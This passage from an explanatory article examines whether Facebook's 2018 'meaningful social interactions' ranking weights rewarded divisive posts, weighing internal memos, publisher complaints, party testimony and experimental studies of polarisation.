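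Treating political posts "more like any other post" could mean that Meta uses predicted engagement to rank them, since it still lists a predicted comment among the signals it uses for Feed. But Meta does not publish its weights, so it is unclear whether a political post now gains anything from the reshares it is expected to generate.

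## Did the weights favour divisive posts and long arguments?

Critics of the MSI weights make a causal argument with four steps:

1. A post that starts a quarrel collects many comments.
2. Comments earn the most points, so the post scores highly.
3. Facebook shows the post to more people.
4. Publishers and political parties notice, and make more posts of that kind.

The launch weights alone show that comments counted the most. The evidence for the other steps in the argument is weaker, and much of it comes from people who depended on Facebook for an audience.

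### What a quarrel was worth

The best-known example comes from Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, who emailed a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018 to complain that the most divisive material was going viral. He pointed to the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments and 13,000 reshares. Hagey and Horwitz reported that many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with one another about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled to find an audience.

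His figures allow a rough calculation at the launch weights:

| Assumptions | Comments | Reshares | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comment is significant and no reshare has added text | 480,000 | 65,000 | 545,000 |
| The same, but every reshare has enough text to be significant | 480,000 | 390,000 | 870,000 |
| As in the first row, but only strangers are interacting (× 0.3) | 144,000 | 19,500 | 163,500 |

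Comments supply 88% of the points in the first row. They would still supply most of the points if they were all very short, because until late 2020 even a one-character comment counted as 15 likes, according to Merrill and Oremus.

The last row is probably closest to the truth, since people arguing under a publisher's post mostly don't know each other. Even that total may be too high, because MSI counted interactions between users, and a comment addressed to BuzzFeed rather than to another reader may have earned nothing. The totals are also not ranking scores.

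Long arguments score highly because each reply adds points. Unless something limits repeated comments, two strangers who trade 20 significant replies each generate 40 × 30 × 0.3 = 360 points, as much as 360 likes from friends.

Peretti had a commercial interest, because BuzzFeed had built its business on viral posts and the 2018 update had cut its traffic. He also chose the example, and nobody knows how the same post would have done under the old ranking. Some of his other complaints had little to do with quarrels. He wrote that the algorithm favoured "fad/junky science" and gross images, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

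### Do divisive posts draw more engagement?

Arguments obviously produce comments. It is less obvious that divisive posts, as a group, draw more engagement than other posts.

*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) examined six million Facebook posts published by 97 news organisations in six countries between January 2020 and April 2024. Negative posts drew about 13% fewer comments and 15% fewer reactions than other posts. Among political news posts, negative ones drew 18% fewer comments. These results seem to suggest that the weights did not favour divisive posts, but a negative post is not necessarily divisive. A report of a flood is negative and may start no argument, while a list of things white people say can start one without being negative.

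Hostility towards a rival group seems to increase sharing more than general negativity does. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites a 2021 analysis of Facebook and Twitter by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, who found that users shared posts about the opposing political side roughly twice as often as posts about their own. Language about the other side had nearly five times the effect of negative language.

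Even this pattern is not universal. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X (formerly Twitter) drew more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

### Did Facebook show these posts to more people?

In November 2018 a Facebook researcher analysed posts linking to BuzzFeed and found that those with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher then looked at 13 other popular publishers and websites and found the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed. The researcher wrote that "with the incentives we create", some publishers would do the right thing and others would maximise profit at their audience's expense.

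News reports differ on what the researcher measured. Metz describes a link between negative comments and clicks, which matches the memo's title. The Washington Post, in *'Definitely not the results we want'* (2021), reports that stories with more negative comments were more likely to get wide promotion from Facebook's algorithms. Clicks can rise because Facebook shows a link to more people, or because more of the people who see it are curious. Upsetting news could also produce both the hostile comments and the clicks. The memo reports a measurement, unlike Peretti's complaint, but a correlation between negative comments and clicks does not establish that the ranking spread the posts further.

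A randomised experiment from 2020 gives better evidence about the ranking. During the US election campaign, academics working with Meta gave some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook this cut their exposure to uncivil content by almost half. These users also spent about 20% less time on the site, but that drop is too small to explain the fall in exposure. The ranked feed was therefore showing people more incivility than a chronological feed would have.

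The experiment compared whole systems, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the weights, which Facebook had already revised by then. The ranking also did some good, since the share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher in the chronological feed.

*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) looked for a change in 2018 by comparing engagement with the pages of local Republican and Democratic parties in the US. In autumn 2018, the Republican pages began to receive substantially more likes, comments and reshares than the Democratic ones. In the first half of 2019, users shared local Republican posts 1,684,586 times, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). That was twice the Democratic total, even though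 the Democrats posted more often.

The researchers found no similar rise on Twitter, as Engadget reported in *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. This makes a general surge in Republican enthusiasm a less convincing explanation. But the rise came months after the January update and around the midterm elections. The data measure engagement, not how many people saw the posts, and a party label does not show that a post was divisive. Reuning and his co-authors conclude only that it "seems possible" that Facebook's changes were responsible.

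### Did publishers and parties change what they posted?

The main evidence on political parties is an internal Facebook report from April 2019, written after researchers visited several European countries. Parties told them that the 2018 change had made politics worse. They said engagement with positive and policy posts had fallen dramatically, so they were publishing far more negative material. The social media team of one unnamed Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Spanish parties said that they tried not to attack their opponents but that "you use what works". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

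These accounts are self-reported. The 80% figure is a team's estimate of its own output, and blaming an algorithm gave parties a convenient excuse for negative campaigning. But parties in several countries gave similar accounts, and admitting to more attacks on opponents was unflattering.

Public data from Poland partly support them. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined the main parties' official pages for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get many shares, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before, which fits the claim about incentives.

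The parties' own behaviour fits less well. Civic Platform seems to have turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before MSI. Its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The party in Facebook's report may be neither of these, and much of the campaigning happened on unofficial pages that Batorski did not study.

A rise in insults and threats on Facebook in Spain is harder to link to MSI. The risk firm Constella Intelligence found that they rose by 43% on public pages about politics and society in the 15 months after the Catalan independence clashes of autumn 2017. That period began before MSI launched, and the clashes themselves would have prompted many insults.

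Facebook's Civic Integrity team wrote in 2019 that the company was creating "perverse incentives" for publishers. It compared clicks on each outlet's stories with the size of its staff. Small, opinion-heavy sites such as the Daily Wire and Breitbart got more clicks per employee than the New York Times or USA Today. Researchers wrote that publishers were hiring people to repackage other outlets' reporting under divisive headlines. The comparison shows that this approach drew more traffic per employee, but not that MSI increased the advantage. Breitbart, after all, lost nearly half its traffic in the first half of 2018.

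*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* offers a different kind of evidence, based on the public Pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed. In the year after the 2018 update, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than the researchers' model predicted it would have been without the update, and by the fourth year it was 22.1% higher. These are relative increases, so a share of 18% would become about 21% in the first year. The number of political posts barely changed, so the number of non-political posts must have fallen.

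The researchers interpret this as Facebook filtering out non-political posts that drew little engagement. But their data cover what Pages and groups published, whether or not anyone saw it. More likely, non-political Pages posted less after losing their audience. If so, the update made published posts more political overall, but publishers did not necessarily become nastier. The 2018 and 2020 elections may also explain part of the change.

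### Why cutting a score in half could fail

Halving a post's score was usually enough to demote it, because the average post scored only a few hundred and a cut from 400 to 200 could push it below many other posts. But scores had no upper limit, as a data scientist discovered in 2019, so halving did not demote the few posts with scores of up to a billion. Facebook would have to halve a score of a billion 22 times to bring it below 300.

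The weights on likes and comments cannot produce numbers of this size. Even if a viewer were certain to take 100 different actions worth 30 points each, the sum would be only 3,000. Something else in the formula must have multiplied the score or added a very large forecast. One candidate is the weight of up to 600 times that Facebook was using to promote live video. The company capped that weight at 60 after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

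Merrill and Oremus do not say which posts reached a score of a billion, so it is unclear how many divisive posts escaped demotion this way. A limit on scores would have fixed the problem without anyone judging a post's content.

### Whose interactions counted

MSI added up interactions, so someone who commented 20 times could count as much as 20 people who each commented once. This matters because a small minority supplies most of the activity. Hindman, Lubin and Davis (2022), in *Facebook Has a Superuser-Supremacy Problem*, studied 52 million people active on public pages and groups. The most active 3% made 52% of the likes, reshares, reactions and comments. On average, then, a person in that 3% interacted about 35 times as often as a person outside it.

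The researchers also took a random sample of 30,000 users and examined the most active 1%. Of these 300 people, 219 had posted at least 25 public comments in two months. Among the 219, 68% had spread misinformation, posted spam, made bigoted comments or wished violence on others, and most of that group had done several of these things.

According to Quay's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*, Facebook replied that the authors misunderstood News Feed, because it ranks posts "for what we predict each person wants to see". This fairly describes the ranking score, which differs for each viewer, but it does not address the goal metric. The metric's total could still rise if a product change pleased a few prolific commenters and slightly annoyed everyone else. The study covers only public activity, though, and interactions between friends may be less concentrated.

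These heavy users may also be less politically moderate than average. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found a U-shaped pattern in engagement with news, which suggests that people at both political extremes were more likely to comment and react than those in the middle.

### Did the feed change people's attitudes?

A feed can favour divisive posts without making its readers more divided. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, part of the 2020 election project. They randomly assigned consenting US users to three months with either an ordinary feed or one without reshared posts. Reshares normally made up more than a quarter of what people saw.

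Users whose feeds had no reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. They also knew less about the news. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not change measurably.

This is good evidence that removing reshares for a few months has little effect on people's opinions. It is weaker evidence about the MSI weights, because the experiment left comments in place and Facebook had already removed downstream MSI for civic posts. The participants' friends also still had ordinary feeds, and publishers had no reason to change their posts for a small group of volunteers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* likewise notes that publishers report responding to ranking changes in ways that tests on individual users do not capture.

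Meta's involvement is another limitation. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

More recent experiments have found small effects on attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to decrease or increase the number of hostile political posts people saw on X for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts lowered participants' anger while they used the feed by about five points, and seeing more raised it by about the same amount. The experiment also shifted the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about two points on a 100-point scale.

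Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, with 9,386 desktop users over six months. Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the same gap by 1.5 points. Of the two that worked best, one promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from reliable outlets. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook but rose by 19 seconds on X. Although polarisation fell, users reported slightly worse experiences.

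Evidence from outside Facebook also supports the general mechanism. In controlled experiments, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that rewarding engagement while personalising the ranking made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more extreme material. But none of these studies tested the 2018 weights, and those on live platforms could not measure how publishers would respond if everyone's feed changed.

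### Facebook's replies

Facebook's main answer was that polarisation is older than the company. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz, adding that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Another spokesperson argued that if Facebook were the chief cause, polarisation would be rising wherever the site was popular, and said this was not happening.

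These are reasonable answers to the charge that Facebook caused political polarisation. The complaint inside the company was the narrower one that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and encouraged people to make more of them. That could be true in a country that was already divided, or where polarisation was falling for other reasons.

Lars Backstrom, the engineering vice president, was more direct and largely conceded that the score could be exploited. He said that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit the damage.

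### A stand-in for meaning

Many critics see the case as a proxy failure, in which a company optimises something it can measure instead of what it wants, and the two diverge. Haugen made this argument to congressional investigators in December 2021. She said that Facebook maximised engagement and that anger is easier to provoke than other emotions, so the system put "selective pressure" on content to become more extreme. She expected this to continue for as long as MSI and downstream MSI were central to the ranking (House January 6th Committee, *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen*, 2021).

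The MSI ranking increased interactions, but Facebook's own tests give some support to the idea that it did not improve well-being, the public reason for the change. In 2018 the company surveyed 100,000 people and compared users who had the MSI ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. A separate test found that the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. These results are weak evidence that the change failed, however, because ranking changes rarely affect such broad measures enough for a survey to detect.

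According to an internal memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and those posts were also more trustworthy, so the relationship multiplier rewarded something people valued. The problem was that the metric gave so many points to comments and reshares regardless of their content.

Milli and colleagues (2023) measured a similar gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Ranking by engagement selected more partisan and hostile tweets than a chronological feed did, and it did not serve users' stated preferences. But ranking by stated preferences mainly reduced hostility towards the reader's own side, and the researchers warn that it could reinforce existing beliefs.

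Before launch, Facebook knew the change might do harm but not how much. An employee had asked whether the weight on reactions would favour controversial posts, and a colleague had agreed that it might. But James Barnes, a former employee, told the Journal that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

By the end of 2018 Facebook knew considerably more. It had Peretti's email and the memo on negative comments, and Zuckerberg had written that year that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Facebook acted on some of the warnings, but by 2020 it was knowingly tolerating some of the harm to protect the metric. When Zuckerberg considered removing downstream MSI more widely that year, he made the launch conditional on avoiding a material loss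 of MSI.
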